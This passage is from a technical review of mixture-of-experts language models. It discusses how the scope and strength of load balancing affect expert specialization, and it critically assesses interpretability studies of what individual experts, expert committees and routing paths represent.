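A larger set of tokens also gives a less noisy estimate of the loads, which could explain the gain even if the mix of domains didn't matter. To test this, Qiu and colleagues computed the loads from a random sample of the global batch that was only as large as a micro-batch, so it had the global batch's variety of domains but a micro-batch's noise. Perplexity was 8.041, compared with 8.167 for ordinary micro-batches and 8.038 for the full global batch, so variety alone accounted for about 98 percent of the gain. In a longer run on 400 billion tokens, it accounted for 91 percent.

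Weakening the balancing loss helps less than computing it over a wider scope. Halving the weight of the micro-batch loss improved perplexity from 8.167 to 8.154, a tenth of the improvement from the wider scope, and cutting the weight to an eighth gave 8.159. A smaller weight discourages domain specialists less, but it also does less to keep all experts in use.

The timing matters too, as runs that changed scope partway through 100,000 training steps show.

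| Sequences balanced together | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 7.383 |
| 2, then 512 from step 50,000 | 7.322 |
| 2, then 512 from step 30,000 | 7.297 |
| 2, then 512 from step 10,000 | 7.283 |
| 512 throughout | 7.199 |
| 512, then 2 from step 50,000 | 7.373 |

Even widening the balancing scope after a tenth of training recovered only about half of the difference, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to routers settling on their choices early. Narrowing the scope halfway through training removed almost the entire advantage. Experts therefore seem to specialise by domain slowly when the scope is widened late, and to lose that specialisation quickly when it is narrowed.

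Wide balancing slows training. A chip that happens to process only code sends most of its tokens to the code experts, and the chips holding those experts become bottlenecks. In the 43-billion-parameter model, each step took 5.8 percent longer. Adding a weak local constraint, a micro-batch loss with 1 percent of the main loss's weight, reduced the slowdown to 2.6 percent. It also kept most of the benefit of wide balancing, since perplexity rose only from 5.779 to 5.795.

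### Loss and bias at the same scope

The scope over which loads are computed also matters for the bias method. In the 3.4-billion-parameter model, Qiu and colleagues computed the loads for the bias over either 4 or 512 sequences.

| Sequences balanced together | Perplexity with the loss | Perplexity with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.167 | 8.521 |
| 512 | 8.038 | 8.080 |

Widening the scope improved the bias model by 0.44, while the loss and bias methods differed by only 0.04 at the wide scope. That difference may not come from balancing, because the loss models used a softmax and the bias models used a sigmoid.

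According to Qiu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3's developers update the bias using the loads over the whole batch at each training step, and they found that a balancing loss computed over the whole batch gave similar results. So if a model trained with a bias has more specialized experts than one trained with a loss, the reason may be that the loss was computed within sequences or micro-batches. Differences in scope might also explain some of the conflicting comparisons between the two methods, since the original proposal for the bias method did not stress which scope it used.

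### Why balanced routers ignore what all tokens share

The scope experiments show an effect but not how it arises in the router. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the fact that the router is a single matrix. For two tokens with activation vectors x and y, the scores can differ by at most

‖W_r x − W_r y‖ ≤ ‖W_r‖ ‖x − y‖

where ‖W_r‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Tokens with similar activation vectors therefore get similar scores and usually the same experts. The paper also proves a tighter version that counts mainly the directions in which the activations vary most.

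Measurements on pairs of tokens in five pretrained models are consistent with this. The measurements support the abstract's claim that similar activations are sufficient for similar expert use, but not its claim that they are necessary, because tokens with very different vectors sometimes had similar scores too. This can happen because the router has far fewer outputs than inputs, so a difference perpendicular to every row of W_r doesn't change the scores.

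Small differences can still change which experts fill the lower ranks. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 strongest of 2,048 directions, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked one changed on more than 40 percent of tokens.

What a router can separate thus depends on how the model arranges its activation vectors. Balancing affects which parts of that arrangement the router uses. To show this, Wang and colleagues write each token's vector as x = μ + ξ, where μ is common to all tokens and ξ averages to zero. They use a simplified loss, the squared distance between the average router probabilities and 1/N for every expert. The proof has four steps:

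1. When scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear. The probability of expert i is about 1/N + (hᵢ − h̄)/N, where hᵢ is its score and h̄ is the average score over all experts for that token.
2. In the average over tokens, the contributions of ξ cancel. What remains for expert i is 1/N + (rᵢ · μ − m)/N, where rᵢ is its row in the router and m is the average of rᵢ · μ over the experts.
3. The loss is therefore about (1/N²) Σ (rᵢ · μ − m)².
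4. This is zero only if rᵢ · μ is the same for every expert. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither the softmax nor the ranking, so μ no longer affects the routing.

For example, suppose tokens are two-dimensional, μ is (3, 0), and tokens differ only in their second coordinate, which is 1 or −1. With router rows (0.1, 0.2) and (−0.1, −0.2), expert 1 scores higher on both kinds of token, because μ gives it a lead of 0.6 and the second coordinate shifts that lead by only 0.4. With rows (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, −0.2), μ adds 0.3 to both scores, so the second coordinate determines which expert scores higher. The loads are then equal, and each expert receives a different kind of token.

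Ignoring μ is harmless here because μ does not distinguish one token from another. Ignoring the batch average becomes a problem when the tokens in a batch share more than tokens in general do. Suppose code tokens have the average vector μ + c and prose tokens μ − c. Over an evenly mixed batch, the average is μ, so the router can still use c to separate code from prose. If the loss applies to code and prose separately, the router has to ignore both μ + c and μ − c, and therefore also c, which is half their difference.

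Wang and colleagues suggest a looser version of this explanation for the micro-batch results. In their account, the shared direction changes from one small batch to the next, which keeps the router from finding the informative directions. They did not test this explanation by pretraining models. The proof also assumes small scores and a router trained only for balance. Real training adds the prediction loss, so they expect routers to weaken shared directions rather than ignore them completely.

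### Finished models with different training recipes

Wang and colleagues looked for this effect in two released models. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with a balancing loss, the activation vectors of different tokens become more alike with depth. After layer 11, the router's outputs do not become correspondingly more alike, and the router's rows have only a small component along the strongest direction the activation vectors share. The router in Trinity-Mini-Base, which uses the bias method, does not suppress the shared direction in this way.

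One would expect this if the loss caused the suppression, because a bias can cancel an expert's constant advantage rᵢ · μ without any change to the rows. But the two models also had different optimisers, AdamW for gpt-oss-20b and Muon for Trinity-Mini-Base. In the Muon model, the activation vectors did not become more alike with depth, so the router had less of a shared direction to suppress.

Unlike the first pair, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight have the same architecture, but they still differ in both optimiser and balancing method. DeepSeek-V2-Lite used AdamW with a balancing loss, while Moonlight used Muon without one. The pattern was the same as in the first pair, so either the optimiser or the balancing method could explain the results for all four models. Training one model with AdamW and a balancing bias, and another with Muon and a balancing loss, would separate the two explanations.

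The measure of suppression can also miss routers that are unaffected by μ, because the proof requires the experts' scores along μ to be equal, not small. If all of a router's rows had the same large component along μ, μ would have no effect on its routing, but the measure would show no suppression. Ahrac and colleagues found that a balancing loss went with more similar router rows, which could reflect such a shared component, although the z-loss also confounded their comparison.

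### Recovering experts from known data

Nobody knows the correct way to divide inputs among experts in a language model, but synthetic data can be generated with a known correct division. In *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026) generated groups of data, each with inputs scattered around its own centre and its own linear rule for the output. They then fitted a mixture of 16 linear experts, with a router that estimates which group an input belongs to.

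There are deliberately more experts than groups, because each expert starts at a randomly drawn data point and, with few experts, some groups may have none nearby. The paper proves that the model converges from such a start if the groups are far enough apart, the experts' linear rules begin close to the right ones, and there are at least on the order of m log m experts for m equally common groups. In experiments, starting with random rules worked nearly as well.

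To test balancing, Candocia and colleagues added a penalty of λ times the KL divergence between the router's average use of the experts and uniform use of all 16. They used two datasets, one with six equally common groups and one with unequal groups equivalent to 3.8 equally common ones. They counted a run as a success if the fitted distribution came within a KL divergence of 0.02 of the true one.

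Without the penalty, the effective number of experts was 6.09 for the equal groups and 3.82 for the unequal ones, almost exactly the true values. All runs succeeded on the equal groups, and 85 percent succeeded on the unequal ones. A mild penalty (λ = 0.1) raised the effective numbers to about 7.0 and 5.4 and left the success rates unchanged. With λ at 0.4 or more, only 25 to 45 percent of runs succeeded.

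Strong balancing hindered recovery even when the groups were equally common, because there were 16 experts but only six groups. Ideally, six experts would each receive one group, or a sixth of the data. The penalty instead pushes all 16 experts toward a sixteenth each, so several experts have to cover one group.

The model can fit the data perfectly even with duplicate experts. For example, the 16 experts could be divided so that four of the groups have three identical experts each and the other two have two each, which gives a KL divergence from uniform use of only about 0.017. Even at λ = 1, the best solution to the penalised problem therefore has a fitting error of at most 0.017, apart from sampling error, and would count as a success. The failures probably occurred because training did not reach a good solution within its 10,000 updates, rather than because balancing ruled one out.

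The penalty also affected how many experts the models needed after training. Candocia and colleagues kept only the experts with the largest learned weights and did no retraining. Models trained without the penalty reached their best accuracy with about as many experts as there were groups, while strongly balanced models needed nearly all 16. In the balanced models, an expert's load was a poor indicator of whether the data required a separate expert.

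Only λ changed within each dataset, so this is causal evidence, but for a much simpler system than a language model. The true groups were well separated and fewer than the experts, and the model had no top-k rule that could leave an expert without training signal. A language model probably has more useful distinctions to make than it has experts, and its router can collapse without balancing. The experiment shows that using experts evenly is a poor sign of successful training, but it doesn't show that large models would do better without balancing.

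### Balance and specialization can coexist

The code and prose specialists show that experts can specialize perfectly even when the load is perfectly balanced over a batch. More generally, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* that, for k = 1, any batch can be divided into non-overlapping regions, one per expert, with the same number of tokens in each.

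The proof orders the tokens by their position along an arbitrary direction in the activation space, then cuts the ordered list into equal blocks, one for each expert. With eight tokens and four experts, the two lowest tokens go to expert 1, the next two to expert 2, and so on. Parallel planes separate the blocks, so each expert gets one connected slice of the space.

The slices need not correspond to anything meaningful, because the construction works with any direction. The proof also does not show that training would produce these regions, and it applies to only one batch at a time. In a batch of code, the construction gives every expert an equal slice of the code, while a batch of prose may need cuts in different places. The result does not guarantee that an expert receives the same kind of token from batch to batch, so it is consistent with the harm from micro-batch balancing.

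Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*. Balancing restricts each expert's total router weight across tokens, so the router can still strongly prefer one expert on a single token. If two tokens use the same two experts, the weights might be 0.5 and 0.5 on both tokens, or 0.9 and 0.1 on one and 0.1 and 0.9 on the other. Each expert's weights add up to 1 in both cases, but the router has a clear preference on each token only in the second.

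These proofs show that balancing and specialization can be compatible. They do not predict the effect of a particular balancing loss, which depends on its scope, its strength and the path training takes.

### Losses that reward specialization

If experts can specialize while their loads stay balanced, an additional loss might encourage specialization. Guo and colleagues argue that a balancing loss alone causes a self-reinforcing decline in specialization. It sends some tokens to experts that do not suit them, so the experts learn from overlapping sets of tokens and become more alike. The router then scores the experts more evenly because they differ less.

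Load balancing can make experts overlap, and two additional losses can counter this. An orthogonality loss pushes the outputs of the experts selected for the same token towards perpendicular directions. A variance loss encourages the router to give each expert high scores on some tokens and low scores on others. In fine-tuning experiments, the two losses reduced the overlap between experts by up to 45 percent and improved benchmark results by a relative 23.8 percent at most, while the loads stayed about as balanced as before.

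Hu and colleagues also use two losses. One is a similarity penalty, which applies when two experts selected for the same token have similar internal activations. The other is a coupling loss, meant to make tokens follow consistent paths of experts from layer to layer. Hu and colleagues compared several combinations by pretraining a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 64 experts.

| Added to the balancing loss | Perplexity |
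|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.50 |
| Similarity penalty | 12.44 |
| Coupling loss | 12.33 |
| Similarity penalty and coupling loss | 12.27 |
| z-loss | 12.33 |
| Guo and colleagues' two losses | 12.71 |

Most of the improvement came from the coupling loss, which may have little to do with paths between layers. For each token, its formula multiplies the probability of each expert in one layer by the probability of each expert in the next, then adds up the k largest products for every expert in the earlier layer. These products always involve the same k experts in the next layer, because multiplying that layer's probabilities by a common factor doesn't change their order. The earlier layer's probabilities sum to 1, so the total is the combined probability of the k highest-scoring experts in the next layer.

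As written, the coupling loss thus rewards decisive routing within a layer, regardless of which expert processed the token before. Hu and colleagues' own proof that the loss is compatible with balance shows how little it requires. The proof assigns experts in rotation, according to a token's place in the batch. This assignment satisfies the coupling loss and balances the load perfectly, even though it ignores the token's content.

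Decisive routing does not guarantee better predictions. Guo and colleagues propose a pair of losses that includes a variance loss, which encourages strong preferences among experts. In Hu and colleagues' pretraining runs, the pair raised perplexity at every model size. When used to fine-tune three models with about 16 billion parameters, it improved 18 of 24 benchmark scores, though several of the differences were within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues' method, which combines a similarity penalty and a coupling loss, improved 23 of 24. This comparison warrants some caution because they were testing a competing method against their own.

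These experiments are causal evidence about the effects of the added losses. They don't measure how much specialization the balancing loss removed, because every comparison keeps some form of balancing.

### Separate balance for images and text

Wide balancing has another drawback: the loads are even only for the mixture of tokens used in training. If users of the code and prose model send 80 percent code, the loads become 0.8 and 0.2. More generally, let q_A and q_B be the experts' loads on two kinds of token, and suppose the loads are even when a fraction a₀ of the tokens is of kind A. For any other fraction a, they deviate from even use by

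(a − a₀)(q_A − q_B)

The more the experts specialize, the larger q_A − q_B becomes and the more a change in the mixture disturbs the balance.

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Relax Within, Balance Across*, studied balancing in models that process images and text, where the share of image tokens depends on the number and resolution of the images. They split each feed-forward block of Qwen3-VL-4B into four experts, with two active per token, and fine-tuned the model for one epoch. With an ordinary balancing loss over all tokens, the expert loads from images and from text became skewed in nearly opposite directions, which partly cancelled in the total. When resolution changed the share of image tokens, the total imbalance varied more than fivefold with the same router. A formula based on the loads at a single resolution predicted the imbalance at five resolutions with an average error of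 0.006.

ReBA computes one balancing loss for images and another for text, and weights each by its share of the tokens. The image loss counts every image equally, however many tokens it has. It applies to the average over images, so individual images may still favour different experts.

| Balancing loss | CV for images | CV for text | CV for all tokens | Gap between image and text loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
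| All tokens together | 0.447 | 0.445 | 0.273 | 0.798 |
| ReBA | 0.099 | 0.110 | 0.077 | 0.137 |

The gap is the sum, over all experts, of the absolute difference between image load and text load. It is 0 if images and text use each expert equally often and 2 if they have no expert in common. ReBA therefore made the balance more stable by removing most of the specialization by modality.

Balancing did not make single images more distinctive in their use of experts. Imbalance within single images fell from an average CV of 0.48 to 0.21, while the percentage of it due to differences between images rose from 19 to 79. Multiplying each percentage by the squared average CV gives a rough estimate of the variation between images, which changed only from about 0.04 to 0.03. The percentage rose mainly because the preferences that all images shared had disappeared.

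ReBA resembles micro-batch balancing in that it enforces balance within a narrower group of tokens. Yet its average benchmark score was 66.1, compared with 65.8 for the ordinary loss, and on three other models the two methods also scored within 0.3 points of each other. All runs for a given model started from the same checkpoint, so the balancing method caused the difference in loads. ReBA may still lower scores in pretraining, because these tests used models with only a few large experts and a short fine-tuning run. Wu and colleagues also found large gaps between image and text loads in Qwen3-VL-MoE-30B and Qwen3.5-MoE-35B, but they measured finished models, so their results don't show that balancing over all tokens produced the gaps.

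Having experts specialize by modality may not be useful in every layer. In *Seeing but Not Thinking*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B the same mathematics problems as text and as images of that text. Accuracy was 92.8 percent on the text and 87.4 to 89.0 percent on three versions of the images. For the image versions with lower accuracy, the model's choice of experts in the middle layers also differed more from its choice for the text. Most experts that favour mathematics are in these layers. Raising the router's scores for experts suited to the task improved accuracy on visual reasoning by up to 3.17 percent across three models. This shows that the choice of experts affects a trained model's answers, but it does not show whether balancing during training caused the poor choices.

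## What individual experts represent

Someone who says that an expert specializes in code may be making any of four claims:

- The router selects the expert more often for code than for other text.
- A short description covers what the expert responds to or what it writes.
- The description predicts when the expert is active on new text.
- Removing or steering the expert changes the model's output as the description implies.

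Showing that an expert favors certain tokens does not establish that a short description fits them, that the description holds generally, or that the model depends on the expert. An expert might process 30 percent of code tokens and 5 percent of prose tokens, yet handle such a mixture of brackets, names and comments that no short description fits. A description can also fit an expert's twenty strongest examples but fail on ordinary tokens. Even when a description predicts well, removing the expert may have little effect if other experts can do the same work.

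### Neurons inside experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, first compared single neurons in MoE models and in dense models, which have one feed-forward block per layer. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or an element of LaTeX, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They picked the k neurons whose average activation differed most between the two halves and trained a classifier to detect the concept from those neurons alone. If the classifier is accurate with only one neuron, that neuron tracks the concept closely.

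Across 12 models, experts often reached nearly perfect F1 scores with a single neuron, while dense models needed more neurons. OLMoE, with 1 billion active parameters, clearly beat a 7-billion-parameter dense model from the same family. Models that activate a smaller fraction of their experts also scored higher.

Two steps in this procedure favour MoE models. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it, so routing had already done part of the classification. When most of an expert's tokens contain the concept, a classifier that always predicts yes scores well, as does the explanation "always active" for a very dense latent. They also reported the best expert in the best layer for each concept. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, while a dense model has one block per layer. Sparser models tend to have more experts (Mixtral has 8 per layer and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128),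 so the trend with sparsity may partly reflect having more experts to choose from.

### Describing whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then described hundreds of experts automatically. For each expert, they found the 20 text sequences with the largest output, measured as the router weight times the length of the expert's output vector. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of the expert from these sequences and the tokens that the expert promoted most. Another model then judged which of 20 new examples fitted the description. The expert was active in ten of these examples, and other experts from the same layer were active in the rest.

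Most descriptions had F1 scores above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. One OLMoE expert closes LaTeX brackets, and another completes the rules of role-playing games. One Qwen3 expert responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow tasks rather than covering whole domains or reacting to single tokens.

The descriptions are based on each expert's strongest outputs, which may not be typical. OLMoE activates 8 of 64 experts per token, so the average expert processes 12.5 percent of all tokens. Closing LaTeX brackets make up far less of ordinary text, so most of the LaTeX expert's tokens must be something else unless its load is very low. Load balancing makes very low loads less likely, so it can send unrelated tokens to a specialized expert, much as an exact quota makes a latent fire where its feature is absent.

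Another test used 30 OLMoE experts, with 20 new sentences for each. Every sentence contained a word that should activate the expert and a later word that the expert should promote. For example, in "address the elephant in the room", the last "the" should activate an expert that promotes "room". The expert was usually among the eight largest contributors to the target word's score, but only eight experts are active, so any active expert with a positive contribution would be. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not select the expert in 80 percent of cases, but an average expert is not selected 87.5 percent of the time anyway. The useful evidence is the contrast with the matching sentences, where the router consistently selected the expert. The test measured each expert's direct contribution to a score without removing any experts, so it does not establish the fourth claim.

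### Several unrelated features in one expert

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that a typical expert combines many narrow features from unrelated subjects. Text contains far more narrow topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. It is an open question whether the topics and constructions handled by the same expert are related.

To find out, they identified the 20 SAE latents that best predict each expert's selection and sorted explanations of the latents into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, its latents should all fall into one cluster. On average, an expert's 20 latents fell into 10.8 clusters in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in one of gpt-oss-20b. Random assignment would give about 16.6, so the experts are somewhat coherent but far from having one subject each. The one-cluster standard is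 strict, however, because a single subject such as mathematics could span several clusters.

Lasy and colleagues give two theoretical reasons for this mixing. First, features that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, just as features in superposition share neurons. Second, balancing load within small batches adds to the mixing by spreading each subject over many experts. The experiments on balancing scope indirectly support this second reason.

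Descriptions built from several latents predicted expert selection with a score of 0.60 on OLMoE and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b. On gpt-oss-20b, descriptions based on which tokens an expert receives scored only 0.30. Herbst and colleagues report higher scores, but they started from the tokens on which an expert's output is largest. Lasy and colleagues explain the router's choices, including those where the chosen expert's output may be very small.

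*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) examines experts' outputs. An MoE layer sums these outputs, so a latent's activation can be split into a contribution from each expert. Most pairs of experts share almost none of the latents they dominate, and about half of the latents each expert dominates are unique to it. This also suggests that experts specialise in narrow features rather than domains.

### Same question, different experts

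If experts specialized in mathematical topics, two solutions to the same problem should use similar experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested this on 60 models' solutions to 30 competition problems. They compared which experts three MoE models used on these texts. For each text, they took the smallest set of experts that received 80 percent of the token assignments. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of experts in both divided by the number in either.

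Different models' solutions to the same problem overlapped by about 60 percent, roughly as much as one model's solutions to different problems. Two solutions to the same problem by the same model overlapped considerably more. Changing the model therefore reduced the overlap about as much as changing the problem. This is evidence against experts specializing in particular mathematical topics, but not against experts specializing in LaTeX brackets, because two models may format the same argument differently.

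The figure of 60 percent means little without the size of the sets. In a perfectly balanced layer, it takes 80 percent of the experts to cover 80 percent of assignments, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 67 percent. If each set held half of the experts, the overlap would be 33 percent. The comparison between kinds of pairs is therefore more informative than the 60 percent figure.

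Routing on a prompt also does not predict routing during generation. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave the model Ling-mini pairs of related requests, such as explaining the same concept in plain language and in mathematical language. Expert use was almost identical within each pair while the model read the prompts. During generation, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others.

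The effect was extreme in the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, where a difficult exam question and an article about Wimbledon activated the same experts. When the researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, chosen by their use on a single paragraph, the prediction loss on prompts rose by less than 10 percent. The loss rose substantially once the text included the model's answers, so a test on prompts alone would have made the removed experts look useless. The effect was weaker without the chat template and did not appear to a comparable degree in ERNIE-4.5, which is not a reasoning model. It may therefore come from the fixed opening that gpt-oss-20b gives its answers.

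### Standing committees

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Illusion of Specialization* that a few experts dominate in every domain. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains and averaged the router's weights for each expert within each domain. They call a group of experts a "standing committee" if its members rank in the top k in more than 80 percent of domains and have the best combinations of high and stable rank. Committees had one to five members and received up to 70.5 percent of the routing weight in a layer.

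This can happen in a balanced model because Wang, Xu and colleagues by default recorded the routing only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words, such as "Answer:", whatever the subject. The last token of an 80-token prompt is 1.25 percent of its tokens, and the average expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite processes 9.4 percent of tokens, so an expert could process every final token and still have an average load.

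The concentration figures fit this explanation. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and ranges from 0, when all experts have equal shares, to nearly 1, when one expert has everything. If the router always picked the same k of N experts and weighted them equally, the coefficient would be 1 − k/N.

| Model | Active experts | Gini with the same k experts every time | Measured Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
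| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.906 | 0.921 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.938 | 0.947 |

The measured values are only slightly higher. The largest committee share has a similar explanation. It belongs to four experts in a layer where six are active, and four of six equally weighted experts would hold 67 percent. The figures therefore mainly suggest that the router picks nearly the same k experts at the sampled position in every domain.

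A comparison with web text in ten languages suggests that a smaller core of experts recurs across very different inputs, but most of the committee depends on the dataset. In the 14 layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite with results for both datasets, 8 of the 32 committee members on MMLU were also members on web text. Random committees of the same sizes would share about one.

Routing weight can also be spread much more evenly in a large model. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) found in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* that about half of the experts in Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters, receive 62 percent of the weight, compared with 50 percent under uniform routing.

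A committee expert, like a dense latent, could be widely used and still have a single function. A latent that represents position is active in every kind of text, and a committee expert might likewise have one role at the end of a question. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly activated the same committee members across domains, which would be consistent with these experts handling grammar or the form of a question.

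As in Switch SAEs, though, a balanced expert cannot cover a very common property by itself the way a dense latent can. If the routed experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite had equal loads, covering a property found on 40 percent of tokens would take at least five of them. DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two shared experts, which avoid this split because they process every token.

### Removing groups of experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues also blocked the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. In three representative layers, accuracy on MMLU fell from 39 percent to between 3 and 12 percent, and the share of unanswered questions rose from 3 percent to between 36 and 38 percent. The model got fewer than 20 percent of the questions it still answered right, which is worse than guessing among four options. The intervention seems to have disrupted answering in general. They did not block random experts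 for comparison, so the drop does not show that the committee matters more than other experts.

Salomone and colleagues included such a control. They used routing data to define six families of 16 experts in Command A+ and fixed their hypotheses before removing any experts. A family counted as a module if removing it did more damage in its own area than removing random experts, and at most a third as much damage in any other area. The table gives the increase in prediction loss, in nats.

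| Family | Own area | Random experts (upper band) | Worst other area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

An increase of 1.80 nats multiplies perplexity by about six. Arabic, Spanish and mathematics all pass the test on these figures, but only Arabic still passes after allowing for sampling error. The result for mathematics also depends on the measure, because removing the mathematics family lowered task accuracy on general reasoning as well.

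For five of the six families, removal therefore did more damage in the family's own area than removing random experts did, but the damage was selective in only one of those cases. The first claim holds here, and the fourth mostly fails. Salomone and colleagues also cite an audit by Engmann and colleagues, who found that no routing statistic predicts how much damage removing an expert does.

Each family appears to be a set of 16 expert numbers that Salomone and colleagues blocked in every layer. Experts with the same number in different layers are separate networks, so a family could contain many experts unrelated to its label. Choosing each family's experts separately in each layer might make the families more selective.

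### Steering single experts

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, tested the fourth claim on much simpler experts. Their models have 76 to 84 million parameters and 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Each expert reads one direction a and writes one direction b:

output = b · SiLU(a · h)

Here h is the activation vector and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The expert works much like an SAE latent, except that it is trained together with the language model. The router maps each token to a point in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose learned positions have the highest cosine similarity to that point.

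Ternovtsii and Bilak listed the ten words that each of these experts promotes most. For about 15 percent of experts, all ten belonged to one clear category, while 65 percent were moderately polysemantic. A single output direction therefore does not guarantee a single meaning, contrary to their claim that these experts are monosemantic by construction.

For the clear cases, the descriptions did predict the effects of interventions. Moving tokens towards the position of an expert for words such as "before" and "after" raised the probability of time-related words by a median of 321 percent over 44 prompts, with an increase on 98 percent of them. Blocking a time expert lowered that probability by 34 percent. Blocking a geography expert lowered the probability of place names by 23 percent, and replacing that expert's output direction lowered it by 46 percent.

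The control for blocking was weak. Blocking experts at random had no effect, but a random expert among 1,024 is rarely active on a given token, and blocking an inactive expert changes nothing. Blocking another active expert would be a fairer comparison. Blocking the experts chosen for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" also had almost no effect, because the router seldom selected them on the test prompts.

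Steering is also not entirely specific to one expert, because moving a token changes its similarity to every expert in the layer. When Ternovtsii and Bilak steered towards both time and geography in the same layer, the effect on time words fell from 567 to 41 percent. Steering towards time in one layer and numbers in another barely reduced the effects. An ordinary linear router allowed comparable steering, so cosine routing mainly makes suitable experts easier to find.

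### Experts designed to be interpretable

Models with such simple experts need very many of them; Ternovtsii and Bilak cite Monet, which has about 262,000. More experts mean a smaller average load for each, so balancing conflicts less with narrow experts. In a layer with only 64 experts, an equal share of the work is far too large for an expert on one chemical compound.

The balancing loss can still undo some of this benefit. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) uses a "bandpass" loss that penalises an expert only if its load falls below 0.05 percent or rises above 0.40 percent. The model has 256 experts, so the average load is 0.39 percent, almost at the upper limit. At most six experts can be near the lower limit without pushing others above the upper one. The loss therefore leaves less room for common and rare specialists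 than its range suggests. Experts can go outside the limits, but the penalty is lowest when they are used almost equally. An upper limit of several times the average would allow far more variation.

*Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) gives each expert its own output coordinates without changing how the router selects experts. In an ordinary MoE layer, all experts write to the same coordinates, so their contributions mix. On a task where the causes behind the data were known, the two designs had the same accuracy, and their routers separated the causes about equally well. But removing one expert's coordinates affected a narrower set of causes in the new design.

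### Unit, layer and measure

Much of the disagreement comes from how experts are measured. OLMoE appears to have narrow task experts when judged by its strongest outputs, experts with many unrelated features when judged by the latents that predict selection, and a core of experts shared by all domains when judged by its final tokens. All three can be true, because an expert that closes LaTeX brackets may also process many other tokens, and the router may select it at the end of most questions.

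Counting how often an expert is selected also treats strong and weak contributions alike. In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2025) kept only the highest-weighted of six routed experts in DeepSeekMoE, and perplexity rose by about 5 percent. The other five matter much less on a typical token, although each counts as much in a load statistic. The paper also reports cosine similarities of up to 0.95 between the hidden states with one expert and with all six, but those hidden states include the residual stream, which would make them similar even if the experts' outputs differed.

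A sequence of experts across layers can be easier to interpret than a single expert. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, grouped tokens by the path they take through the top-ranked experts in layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. Tokens with the same path often had the same role, even in different languages. One group contained words for "overseas" in English and Chinese, and another contained brand names.

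With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths. Tokens on the same path share an expert in every layer, so one would expect them to be more alike than tokens that share only one expert. To isolate the router's role, Ye and colleagues clustered tokens using only the part of the activation vector that the router can read, only the rest, or the whole vector. At least 95 percent of clusters were interpretable in every case. But samples of ten tokens contained an average of 4.3 distinct tokens when clustered by the part the router reads, compared with 1.1 for the rest and 1.4 for the whole vector. The part the router reads therefore groups different words by their role, while the rest mostly groups repetitions of the same word.

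Differences in measurement do not explain every conflict between results. Blocking a few committee experts in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite was disastrous, while blocking up to 32 of the most widely shared experts in Command A+ lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by only about 11 percentage points. However, the Command A+ test used 80 questions, and the models differ greatly in size. Blocking equally active experts from outside the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite would show whether the committee is unusually important or whether losing any active expert badly harms that model.
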